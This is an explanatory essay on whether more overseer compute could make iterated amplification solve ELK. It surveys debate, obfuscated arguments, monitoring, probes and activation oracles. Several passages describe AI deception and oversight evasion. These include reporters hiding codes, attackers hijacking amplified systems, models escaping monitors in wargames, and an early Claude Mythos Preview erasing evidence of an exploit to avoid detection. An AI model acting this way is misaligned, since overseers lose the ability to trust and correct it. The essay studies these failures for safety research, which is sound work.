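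*ReSAIL* (2026) addresses the collapse of an AI agent's performance over repeated cycles of self-distillation. It selects which steps to distill and preserves useful behavior from earlier cycles. Preserving behavior could also preserve faults, so an owner using IDA might prefer to restart from the same initial model in each round and train it on labels from the latest amplified system. New abilities would then pass between rounds only through the labels, which people can at least inspect. Restarting wouldn't remove anything undesirable already in the initial model. In one of Roe and colleagues' experiments, a trait present at the start lasted at least twenty cycles.

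## The case that more compute would not be enough

In *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, Murphy found it encouraging that ARC's main published objection to IDA concerned compute. If only compute were missing, an owner with unlimited money could have an honest reporter. A reader asked ARC whether ELK would be solved if cost didn't matter, and one of its researchers guessed that it would not. The researcher said that using AI to improve people's understanding probably "doesn't work anyway, at least not without a lot of work", although the failures were less obvious and the counterexamples weirder.

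Training data would still be finite, and ARC had no scheme for collecting it, so a model could fit every example and behave differently elsewhere. It also wasn't clear that a team of assisted people would work out all the science, however long they took. Even if they did, the researcher thought that systems with goals of their own would probably arise inside the process and overtake the team, which would make a slow overseer dangerous as well as expensive.

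In another answer, ARC said it didn't know how to solve ELK even with a method that needed a very large amount of compute, and guessed that finding one would take researchers most of the way to a full solution. But it also said it felt as though having AI do science would work with enough compute, which is partly why its report emphasized how much compute a solution would need. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its contest announcement, ARC said it expected that people could eventually understand the facts they were missing, given enough time or AI help.

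These answers are compatible because ARC can expect people to succeed eventually without having a method that guarantees success. Murphy's proposal could still be a good bet in practice for someone with the resources to try it. How good a bet it is depends on several problems that extra compute might not fix.

### A model without a diamond in it

If gradient descent learns about the world more cheaply than science does, people might use a similar search to improve their own picture of the world. Christiano and colleagues consider a speculative version of this called imitative generalization. In the vault, it would work roughly as follows:

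1. Define the changes people could make to their picture of the world, such as adding a variable or replacing a whole group of them.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts a person with AI assistants would make after adopting any given change. Nobody then has to try out each change in person.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts of what the camera shows, using about as much compute as it would take to train the unaligned benchmark.
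4. Have a person adopt the winning change, operate the vault with it, and label what happens.

If the search finds the transistor effect, the operator can stage thefts that expose a reporter limited to what science could have discovered with the same amount of compute.

The search scores candidate models only on their forecasts. One candidate might keep "diamond" and "robber", add a rule about transistors, and forecast 97 percent of test clips correctly. Another might replace every familiar variable with a billion numbers and a rule for updating them, and forecast 98 percent correctly. The search would pick the second. With enough help, a person could apply its rule and forecast that the last frame will show a diamond on its pedestal, but the model contains nothing they could check to learn whether the diamond is there.

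Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the person and the model divide the world into different basic things. Requiring the model to keep a variable labeled "diamond" wouldn't solve the problem, because the search could find a model that keeps the label but uses the variable for whatever improves its forecasts. A longer search wouldn't solve it either, since it would only find a model that forecasts better.

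However, this is weaker evidence against a generous compute budget than it may seem. ARC turned to imitative generalization because science might take too much compute. An owner with enough compute for any amount of science could keep the familiar concepts and add to them gradually. Ontology mismatch is a problem for that owner only if science never catches up, or if the assistants adopt an opaque model as a shortcut.

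There is also a good reply within the original budget: people can study the winning model once they have it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the code for our universe by aliens who are simulating it, along with the program that turns the simulation into video. Working out the rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could watch it run alongside pictures of themselves walking and talking, and might find the right correspondence between the two in a few years, which could then seem obviously correct.

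ARC wasn't satisfied with this reply because it wanted a procedure for recognizing the correct correspondence in any model, even if the procedure would take too long to run in practice. Without one, people and their assistants again have a model that forecasts well but no reliable way to get information about the diamond from it.

Many entries in ARC's contest tried to favor the correct correspondence without relying on people to recognize it. In some proposals, a second AI uses the reporter's answers for another task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and trainers reward the reporter when its answers help. A direct translator should do well because its answers contain information about what happened. But ARC pointed out in its results that a reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. Entrants suggested ways to block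 the simplest codes, and ARC then had to assume that a reporter could efficiently hide information in its choice among possible worlds that all fit the video.

Another proposal considers a series of thefts in which the robber's screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until in the tenth theft it goes up between two frames of video and no viewer can see it move. What happens in the vault changes very little between the ninth theft and the tenth, so the direct translator gives similar answers. The human simulator says the diamond is gone in the ninth and safe in the tenth. Trainers could penalize such sudden changes, but they would need a way to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the predictor but greatly changes what it represents, so the direct translator might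 be the reporter whose answers seem to change too suddenly.

Neither proposal depends much on the overseer's compute, so a breakthrough in this area could make both the low-compute scheme and the high-compute one safer.

### Problems that may not divide

IDA relies on people being able to split hard questions into easier ones. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One possibility he listed was that important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and yet impossible to split up safely. One commenter gave the example of a solution that comes to mind suddenly after months of work. People can't observe the steps that produced it, so it is hard to see how they would divide them among helpers.

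Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, raised a similar objection in 2018. As in Christiano's example of the relativity textbook, he imagined copies of a person who each work for one day, which is only long enough to learn algebra. One way for them to invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method of training neural networks, would be to carry out, step by step, the instructions of a program that understands calculus when none of them does. But then the program would be doing the thinking, and the good intentions of the people carrying it out would not affect its aims.

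Yudkowsky compared this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for replying to messages in Chinese. The room can hold a conversation about restaurants, but the person inside can't use it to order a dish they want.

He also doubted that longer thinking would keep improving results. A Go network might find somewhat better moves when it runs for longer, but if those gains level off, repeated distillation without AlphaGo's outside score won't improve it further.

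Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. He also agreed that combining well-meaning helpers doesn't automatically produce a well-meaning system, but he argued that misalignment results from particular kinds of optimization, such as a search for whatever wins approval. He hoped to start with weak helpers that didn't optimize in these ways and combine them so that the system became more capable without starting to do so. He accepted that if the helpers ran a harmful search anyway, that would mean going "back to square one".

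They disagreed partly about distillation. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is much easier to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube than to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. A perfect copy of a trusted person would avoid this problem, but an imperfect one might not. Christiano didn't expect perfect copies, so he planned to have a smarter overseer inspect each new model with help from a second model, which would share the new model's weights and explain what the new model was doing.

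That second model is very similar to ARC's reporter. If IDA needs such a model in every round to stay safe, it can't simply supply the solution to ELK, because it already depends on solving a similar problem. The version inside IDA should be easier, since the overseer is supposed to be smarter than the model it inspects. Still, Christiano said he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if someone showed that this kind of oversight was impossible.

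Another of Yudkowsky's doubts, about imitating people, looks weaker now. He thought that doing this well enough for the scheme would be a huge and probably dangerous demand on an AI system. A participant in a later discussion replied that progress in language models had made this view look much worse than it did in 2018.

In 2022, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made a similar criticism based on experience with human organisations. He called the full tree of assisted people an infinite bureaucracy and argued that it would work badly, as real bureaucracies do. He cited an experiment by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, in which people worked on programming problems in relay. Each person had ten minutes and left notes for the next, and the results were poor.

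Rohin Shah, who defended the approach against Wentworth, had predicted this. For one of the problems, Shah expected the relay to take more than fifty times as long as one person working alone, or over 250 hours of work split among 1,500 people. He thought the relay might never solve it unless it included someone who could solve the whole problem in ten minutes. A 45-minute problem seemed much more manageable to him, perhaps because the fifth person would ignore the earlier notes and work out the answer.

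An engineer in the same discussion explained why short turns make design work so much harder. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not have designed the same product as a team of ten, because the people on a design team have to keep explaining things to each other. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip may turn out to be a misunderstanding of what the customer needs.

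These are good reasons to doubt that ten-minute pieces are enough, but the relay tested an especially hard case. Shah thought that thirty minutes each would have helped considerably. Developers can also work out a detailed way of cooperating once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a human organisation has to train each new employee. Wentworth accepted this point, but thought that if the approach depended on it, its supporters should make it central and test it on people.

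Shah also noted that a hundred rounds with two subquestions each would approximate a team of 2^100 copies, and that a team so much larger than any human organisation might be able to use new strategies. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. In a very large tree, a helper near the bottom might ignore its question and send up a message that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. If the message is persuasive, each level passes it on, whether or not it is true. With enough helpers producing such messages, those that reach the top will be the most persuasive of a huge number. This selection for persuasiveness could happen even if every helper were honest.

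Experiments would help assistants check their answers about the vault. Testing the steel with a drill would expose a persuasive mistake about its strength, but a mistake about tampering that leaves every sensor reading normal could go unnoticed for much longer. Wentworth thought that a few unsplittable subproblems, or even one, could defeat a scheme that relies on splitting everything. An owner could try using more compute to give each assistant more time, but would also need a model that remained trustworthy while working on larger pieces.

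### Wrong answers with no flaw anyone can find

Even when people can split a question, the pieces may be no easier to check than the whole. In 2020, Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments, a problem of this kind that had come up in experiments with debate. A dishonest debater makes an argument with a great many steps. The other debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, and therefore that some step is wrong, but can't find it.

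For example, suppose someone multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a number N with thousands of digits. A fast test shows that N isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime, and splits this into a million smaller claims, each stating that N has no factor in a certain range. All but one of these are true. If the honest debater has to pick one to challenge, the chance of picking the false one is one in a million. The dishonest debater may not know which one is false either.

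The same thing could happen in IDA without anyone trying to deceive. A person asks whether a plan would leave the diamond in the vault, and the assistants return a thousand steps that each look right. If one is wrong and nobody can tell which, the person may accept the answer, and distillation then trains the next model to give it. Reinforcement learning could make this worse by rewarding a model for any argument in which the overseer found no flaw. More compute would allow more checking, but some flaws could take an infeasible amount of checking to find.

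Earlier work on debate avoided the problem by requiring a debater to write out the entire argument in a form people could judge. This protects the honest side but loses the main benefit of splitting a question, that the judge needs to look at only a small part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting and changes what each side has to do.

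One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. A second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question a person can judge. The estimator no longer has to find the false step. If neither side can find it, the prover can't show that any of the probabilities is wrong, and the estimator wins.

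In the example of N, the estimator can give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing the smaller factor. Only one range contains it, so these chances add up to 1, which means one of the claims is certainly false. The prover would have to show that one of the chances was too high or too low, which it can't do without knowing more about where the factor is.

Under the theorem, an honest prover with a suitable way to split the claim can win against any dishonest estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its opponent. The proof constructs the estimator's strategy by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, so the prover has to settle on a strategy first. The main results cover questions where a correct "yes" and a correct "no" each have a proof that can be checked in limited time with access to human judgment.

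"Suitable" mainly means stable. Small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion much. The table compares an argument in which all 100 steps must be true with one that relies on at least two of three separate lines of evidence. It assumes the steps are independent.

| Argument | Probability of each part | Probability that the argument holds |
|---|---|---|
| All of 100 steps must be true | 99.9% | 90% |
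| All of 100 steps must be true | 99% | 37% |
| At least two of three lines of evidence must be right | 90% | 97% |
| At least two of three lines of evidence must be right | 88% | 96% |

A change of less than one percentage point ruins the long chain, but a change of two points hardly affects the other argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to distrust an argument that depends so precisely on many uncertain human judgments.

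An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable will lose even if its answer is true, so the stability condition limits how useful the method is. The protection against false arguments doesn't depend on this condition, because a dishonest prover gains nothing from instability. An honest prover needs only one stable argument, and training should teach it to use that one. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and a 2026 revision corrected the definition and the theorem.

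This is a substantial answer to the obfuscation problem for debate that doesn't require an overseer with vastly more compute, but the theorem doesn't apply directly to IDA. In ordinary IDA, the person and the assistants all work on the same answer, and none of them gains anything by assigning accurate doubts. One could add an estimator to each round, reward it for beating the assistant that splits the question, and distill the results. This would put a debate inside IDA, and someone would still have to show that distillation preserves the guarantee.

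The theorem's assumptions also may not hold for the vault. A debate protocol succeeds in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense if training leads to correct answers on almost all questions from a given distribution, but the vault's search might find the few questions that get wrong answers. The predictor may also contain information that no argument people can follow would establish. If its only evidence of tampering is a pattern across a billion variables, the debaters may be unable to turn that pattern into an argument that ends in claims people can judge.

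### Errors over many rounds

Small losses in each round of IDA can add up to a large one, but amplification can correct errors as well as pass them on. If a person asks three copies of a model the same yes-or-no question and goes with the majority, and each copy is wrong 10 percent of the time independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Tripling the compute cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. If distillation then added one percentage point of error in each round, the distilled model's error rate would settle at just over 1 percent instead of growing.

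However, copies of the same model are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because they have the same training. In the next table, each copy is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but on some questions all the copies are wrong.

| Questions that every copy gets wrong | One copy | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 8% | 10% | 8.1% | 8.0% |

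When most of the errors are shared, tripling the compute again achieves almost nothing. If every round added a shared error to half a percent of the answers that were still correct, about 78 percent would remain correct after fifty rounds, however many copies voted. The person could ask the question in different ways or use models with different training, which should make the errors less similar. But if neither the person nor any of the assistants knows a relevant piece of physics, they will share the mistakes that result.

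Some forms of amplification select for mistakes. Eric Langlois, who won $3,000 of Christiano's prize, warned that a person might use the assistants to run a search, by asking them what each possible action would lead to and how good the outcome would be. Suppose the person misjudges one outcome in 10,000, each time rating a terrible outcome as excellent. A search through a million outcomes will include about a hundred of these mistakes, and a larger search would include more. The misjudged outcomes may also have the highest ratings.

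Langlois's prize-winning entry concerned harmful inputs. Christiano had hoped to protect the system by showing each helper only a piece of the input too small to manipulate the helper. Langlois argued that a system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably run any program, given the right input. An attacker might therefore control the whole system without corrupting a single helper, much as some attacks on ordinary software run harmless fragments of existing code in a harmful order. William Saunders added that helpers who see only small pieces may be worse at noticing the attack. The system's designers might have to accept the weakness and hope that such inputs were hard to find.

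Christiano's main answer to the growth of errors is that IDA never has to align a very powerful system all at once. The smartest aligned system available should always be only slightly less capable than the model in training. That small gap would help a team notice errors that the latest distillation introduced. It would help much less with errors inherited from earlier rounds, because the assistants that would have to notice them learned from the same faulty labels.

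## What experiments show about weaker overseers and stronger models

Christiano's answer to the growth of errors relies on keeping the overseer only slightly behind the model in training. Researchers have begun to measure how far behind an overseer can fall and still supervise the model effectively. The disagreement between ARC and Murphy depends on how much of a stronger model's knowledge an overseer with fewer resources can recover, and how that changes as the overseer gets more compute. ARC is right to worry if the overseer needs a growing multiple of the model's compute to keep up, but Murphy's advice to use more compute would work if a small and steady fraction is enough. The experiments so far each measure only part of this, and most don't involve IDA.

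### Games between a weaker guard and a stronger opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". As a rough measure of general ability, they used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. They also gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role. All these ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

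p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and against a Houdini rated 400 points higher it wins one game in eleven.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that a model's rating in a game stays flat until it can play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, then flattens again once it plays perfectly. The paper reports this pattern in a simple game where two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A model that has learned to always leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 already plays perfectly, so more general ability doesn't raise its rating.

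Their four main games are closer to real oversight. The table's last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest model is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's job | What happens as models become more capable | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one Mafia member among the players | Both roles improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
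| Debate | A judge must pick the right side after two AI systems argue for three rounds | The judge improves, the debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must notice a hidden flaw in a program | The attacker improves quickly, the auditor barely | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | The monitor improves, the escaping AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

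An unaided overseer does badly in all four games at this gap, and the estimates fall further as the gap widens. The Debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge in that game would be right half the time by guessing at random.

The trends are more favorable to Murphy. In three of the four games, extra ability helped the overseer more than the model it was overseeing. The exception was Backdoor Code, where smarter attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. When Engels and colleagues looked only at working backdoors, smarter models were no better at hiding them from the auditor, which makes the result less alarming. However, judges showed almost no improvement on one of the four sets of debate questions.

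These results don't show how much compute the improvement requires. A Guard whose rating rises steadily with general ability might still need ten times as much compute for each step up. The Guards also had no assistants and did not split up their task, so the games measure the overseer that IDA starts from, before any amplification. The Houdinis were prompted to deceive, and a person could understand their methods afterwards, unlike an attack that exploits unknown transistor physics.

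### When several small steps beat one large one

Engels and colleagues also calculated what happens when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. IDA's rounds follow the same pattern. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Take the simplest case, in which both roles gain one game point for every point of general ability. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and A the Guard's head start, meaning its rating advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. The chance of success over all n steps is then

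[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ.

The table works this out for a final model 800 points above the first Guard.

| Steps | No head start | Head start of 400 points | Head start of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

Without a head start, dividing the gap into steps lowers the Guard's overall chance of winning, because the Guard has to win every step and has only about a 50% chance of winning even a tiny one. With a head start, a few steps help a lot, but eventually each extra step adds more risk than it removes. When the head start is very large, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, which is about 4.6 here.

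Christiano's small gap protects the process only if the overseer can reliably beat a model of its own ability. Amplification is supposed to give the overseer this advantage by spending compute on assistants. Engels and colleagues treat the advantage as a fixed property of each game, so their results don't show how much of it a given amount of compute would provide. They also simulated only single steps, which leaves out errors that carry over from one round to the next.

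Guan, Wang and colleagues came closer to testing extra compute for the overseer in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They had a weaker model monitor a stronger agent and gave the monitor more time to reason. The extra time helped the monitor detect more, and the gain was larger when it could also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out before answering. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the resulting reasoning also helped. This is some of the best evidence for Murphy, because the overseer improved through extra work rather than a larger model.

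Monitoring depends heavily on what the agent writes down, though. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and forecasts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models improve. If that happens, an IDA overseer could still split a question into pieces, but each helper would do more of its reasoning where the overseer can't see it.

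### Truth that a model knows but doesn't output

Other experiments are closer to ARC's reporter because they train a small component on the internal activations of a model whose answers are unreliable. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) first created such models by fine-tuning language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". For addition problems, for example, a model with "Bob" in the prompt accepts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

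They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. In the most important test, they trained a probe only on Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest ones. This setup resembles the vault owner's situation, in which people can label only simple and honest cases. It also reproduces the ambiguity between the two reporters, because a probe for the true answer and a probe for whatever the model is about to output would do equally well on Alice's questions.

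The probes mostly tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A probe trained to follow Bob did so about 53 percent of the time on average, and a probe trained with correct labels for hard questions did so about 87 percent of the time. The best method recovered 75 percent of the difference, reaching roughly 79 percent. It recovered 89 percent of the difference when it didn't also have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones.

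That result counts against the worry that a reporter will learn to copy the wrong thing. But the recovery was 92 percent for questions about the sentiment of a text and only 40 percent for science questions. The researchers also knew all the answers, and had trained each model to produce them whenever Alice's name appeared. The hard questions were often familiar kinds of questions with larger numbers. Bob's errors were also cruder than those of a reporter that reasons as well as possible from an incomplete human picture.

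In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tests harder. They studied methods that train on easy labeled questions, methods that use no labels, and combinations of the two. In one test, they added a feature unrelated to truth, such as a flattering tone or a change of tense, to solutions to math problems. Performance fell, especially when the feature was prominent. On political claims, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the model was prompted for the truth.

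Another test used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. The training set was half safe, 99 percent safe or entirely safe. An owner training a reporter for the vault might well have only safe examples, with plenty of ordinary security work and none of the theft that matters. Methods without labels did poorly on the half-safe set and often did worse on the others. In a third test, the methods were often as confident about political value judgments as about arithmetic.

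No method did well on all three challenges. Canavan and colleagues warn that when people can't check the answers, a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage. They tested models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, none of which was trying to interfere with the probes.

Test models may also lack the knowledge that researchers attribute to them. *Did you lie?* (2026), which evaluates lie detectors on models of many sizes, surveys this problem. A model fine-tuned to state falsehoods may have come to believe them, in which case a detector that finds no lie is working properly. This uncertainty makes both successes and failures harder to interpret, so it affects ARC's critics and defenders equally.

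### Reporters that answer in words

A probe gives one number, but the vault's owner wants to ask questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads. They used about a million training examples: questions about instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. The correct answers to all of these can be obtained without difficult judgment.

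The tests required the oracle to report information that was not in the text. In one, researchers had trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another, a model had learned facts about a hundred fictional people, such as Maria Silva's favorite food, and the oracle received only the activations from a sentence giving the person's name.

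More training data generally helped. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle did best with the full mixture of data, and in the other two it was within the margin of error. A million examples also did better than 400,000. For the fictional people, accuracy on open models rose from about 5 percent without training to about 14 percent with all of it. (An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, but there the extra data made no clear difference.)

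This is modest support for Murphy, since training on easy questions improved answers that the labels didn't cover. Training an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model also took only 90 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor, far less than the tenth of the predictor's compute that ARC had hoped for. But ARC is worried about the compute that the assistants need, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't need assistants.

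The oracle also failed to recover most of the knowledge. The models could state over 80 percent of the facts about the fictional people when asked openly, but did little better than chance on reworded yes-or-no questions, so some of the facts may not have been in the activations in a form any reporter could use. The oracle often guessed wrong without indicating that it was unsure.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports more serious problems. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pushed for detail, the oracles confidently made things up. In many apparent successes, the oracle had inferred the nearby text from the activations and based its answer on that text. Such an oracle resembles the human simulator, because it answers from what an observer could also read.

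Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training without increasing its amount, which was 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) per run. Their changes raised the score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 means chance. The largest single gain came from better questions. They had another language model split a piece of the studied model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half that the activations from the first half might answer. This labeler had information that the reporter lacked, because it could read what the studied model went on to write.

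That resembles the advantage the vault's operator has when staging a theft. It would be less useful with a model that did its important reasoning without writing it down. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal, though they found the new oracles much less vague and less likely to make things up.

Another experiment used more compute on each answer. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. Taking ten answers to each question and keeping a result only if at least eight agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 percent among the kept answers, but kept only 19.4 percent of the questions. In a hundred questions, the owner would get about 18 correct answers, one wrong one and 81 refusals. That could be useful to an owner willing to reject any plan the reporter is unsure about, but it gives no protection against a mistake the reporter makes every time.

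### What happened when the reporter trained for longer

The most direct evidence on extra reporter training comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, in which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together without labels. One model describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original.

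*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.8 during its training used such descriptions to find cases where the model seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit it had devised, the descriptions characterized the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

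Bazzani and Mossing tested how much hidden knowledge the descriptions contain. They asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to judge a blog author's age, the period when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the text itself or descriptions of its own activations while reading the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking, so it had evidently picked up information from the text that it couldn't report when asked directly.

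Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, did much better than either. For knowledge like this, a capable enough overseer can work things out without the reporter. But Opus is far more capable than the model it was compared with, while the vault's overseer is far less capable than the model it oversees.

Bazzani and Mossing then followed twelve training runs over 500 steps. Results on every test improved sharply in the first 100 steps, then diverged even though the training reward kept rising.

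| What the description should reveal | Change after the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A secret word, or a concept that researchers had inserted into the activations | Improved for most of the remaining training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, or the age of a blog's author | Little change |
| The method behind a mathematical answer, or the period of a book | Got worse |

They suggest three explanations. First, the information may not be in the activations, which could be why nothing helped with hints or ages. Second, it may be there but be of little use for rebuilding the activation, so that longer training replaces it with something more useful. Repeating the original text word for word would also earn a high reward, though an auditor would learn nothing new from it. Third, the reporter may simply need better training, as the secret-word results suggest.

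These results are a problem for a simple version of Murphy's proposal, because doubling the reporter's training could improve one kind of answer and make another worse while the owner saw only a rising reward. The fault is in what the training rewards, so the results don't show that an overseer with more knowledge would fail.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies a related weakness that neither extra compute nor a larger model can remove. The reward doesn't penalize false additions. If a description mentions a robbery on a Tuesday, and the second model doesn't use the day when it rebuilds the activation, "Friday" would earn the same reward.

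Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding another language model as a judge, which rewarded true statements and penalized false ones. They used the judge only for the last 50 training steps, because descriptions became vague and full of hedges when it took part throughout. The accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially. But the judge could assess only claims that the text confirmed or contradicted, so the result doesn't show that the reporter became more honest about anything else. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that fine-tuning an oracle can give it blind spots for particular concepts. A reporter could develop a blind spot for tampering and still do well on other questions.

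### Splitting tasks at equal compute

For IDA to work, splitting a question must help in some way beyond adding compute, and experiments can easily confuse the two. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) finds that language models reason less about each task when several tasks share a prompt, even though nobody told them to, and that they then fail some of the tasks. If a researcher moves each task into its own call and accuracy improves, the model may just have reasoned for longer. A fair comparison gives the model as much compute for the undivided question as for all the pieces combined.

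*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) compares an agent trained to delegate parts of its work with a single agent trained to do everything itself. The single agent had an advantage because it got up to 25 attempts at each problem and only its best attempt counted, although picking out the best one would normally require knowing the answer. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the delegating agent scored 0.320 in 60 steps, while the single agent's best of 25 scored 0.291 in 197 steps.

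This result supports Murphy's view because it shows that a divided system can do better with less compute. It also answers part of the criticism based on human organisations, at least for work that involves finding and combining many pieces of information. Training mattered, since single agents that the researchers placed in a framework for sharing work, without training them to delegate, did worse. The figures include the compute used to answer but not the compute used to train the agents to delegate.

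Dividing the work badly can waste this advantage. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), models write their own plans for breaking up a very long input and call other models on the parts. They often recovered from a bad first split, but the first split still made an important difference to the result. Showing a model examples of good splitting helped even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model also improved after fine-tuning on successful work by a 480-billion-parameter model. Similarly, one model in the 2018 IDA experiments learned to split questions by imitation, though it imitated a short program rather than a larger model.

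Theory gives a reason to expect gains on long problems. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every computable problem has a recursive solution, so any such problem can in principle be split. It also proves that a model that can call itself needs exponentially less context (text in view at one time) than a model that must keep everything in a single sequence. But recursion doesn't shorten the computation. The theorem also covers computations whose individual steps mean nothing to a person, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection about people carrying out a program they don't understand.

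In these studies, the tasks have answers that a computer can score, and training rewards or keeps the work that scores well. A vault's AI would learn from these scores how to divide the work of guarding the camera feed, but not whether the feed was genuine.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have trained an overseer with IDA at different compute budgets and measured how much of a stronger model's knowledge it could recover at each one. The games vary the overseer's ability but give it no assistants. The work on oracles varies the reporter's training but barely varies how much the labeler understands. The work on delegation controls compute but includes no hidden knowledge for an overseer to recover.

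Researchers could reasonably start with the small Python vaults from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They could train a predictor on programs with many kinds of tampering and keep some kinds secret from the overseer. The overseer would begin with a weak model, improve it over several rounds of IDA, and use it to investigate tampering and label examples for a reporter. A second overseer would spend the same compute on one model that answered directly. The researchers would then count how often each reporter was honest about the secret kinds of tampering, and repeat the experiment with larger predictors. As with other held-out tests, the secret kinds couldn't include any that no one had discovered.

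Suppose a reporter counts as adequate if it reveals 95 percent of the secret thefts. The numbers below are invented to show two possible outcomes.

| Compute to train the predictor | Overseer's compute in a result that favors ARC | Overseer's compute in a result that favors Murphy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 200 | 8 |

With the smallest predictor, the overseer adds 50 percent to the compute in both outcomes. With the largest, it adds 200 percent in one and 8 percent in the other. An experiment at a single size could not distinguish the two outcomes. If no amount of compute reached 95 percent, the result would count against Murphy for a different reason, because the reporter would be failing for lack of something other than resources.

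## Whether developers would pay for the costlier method

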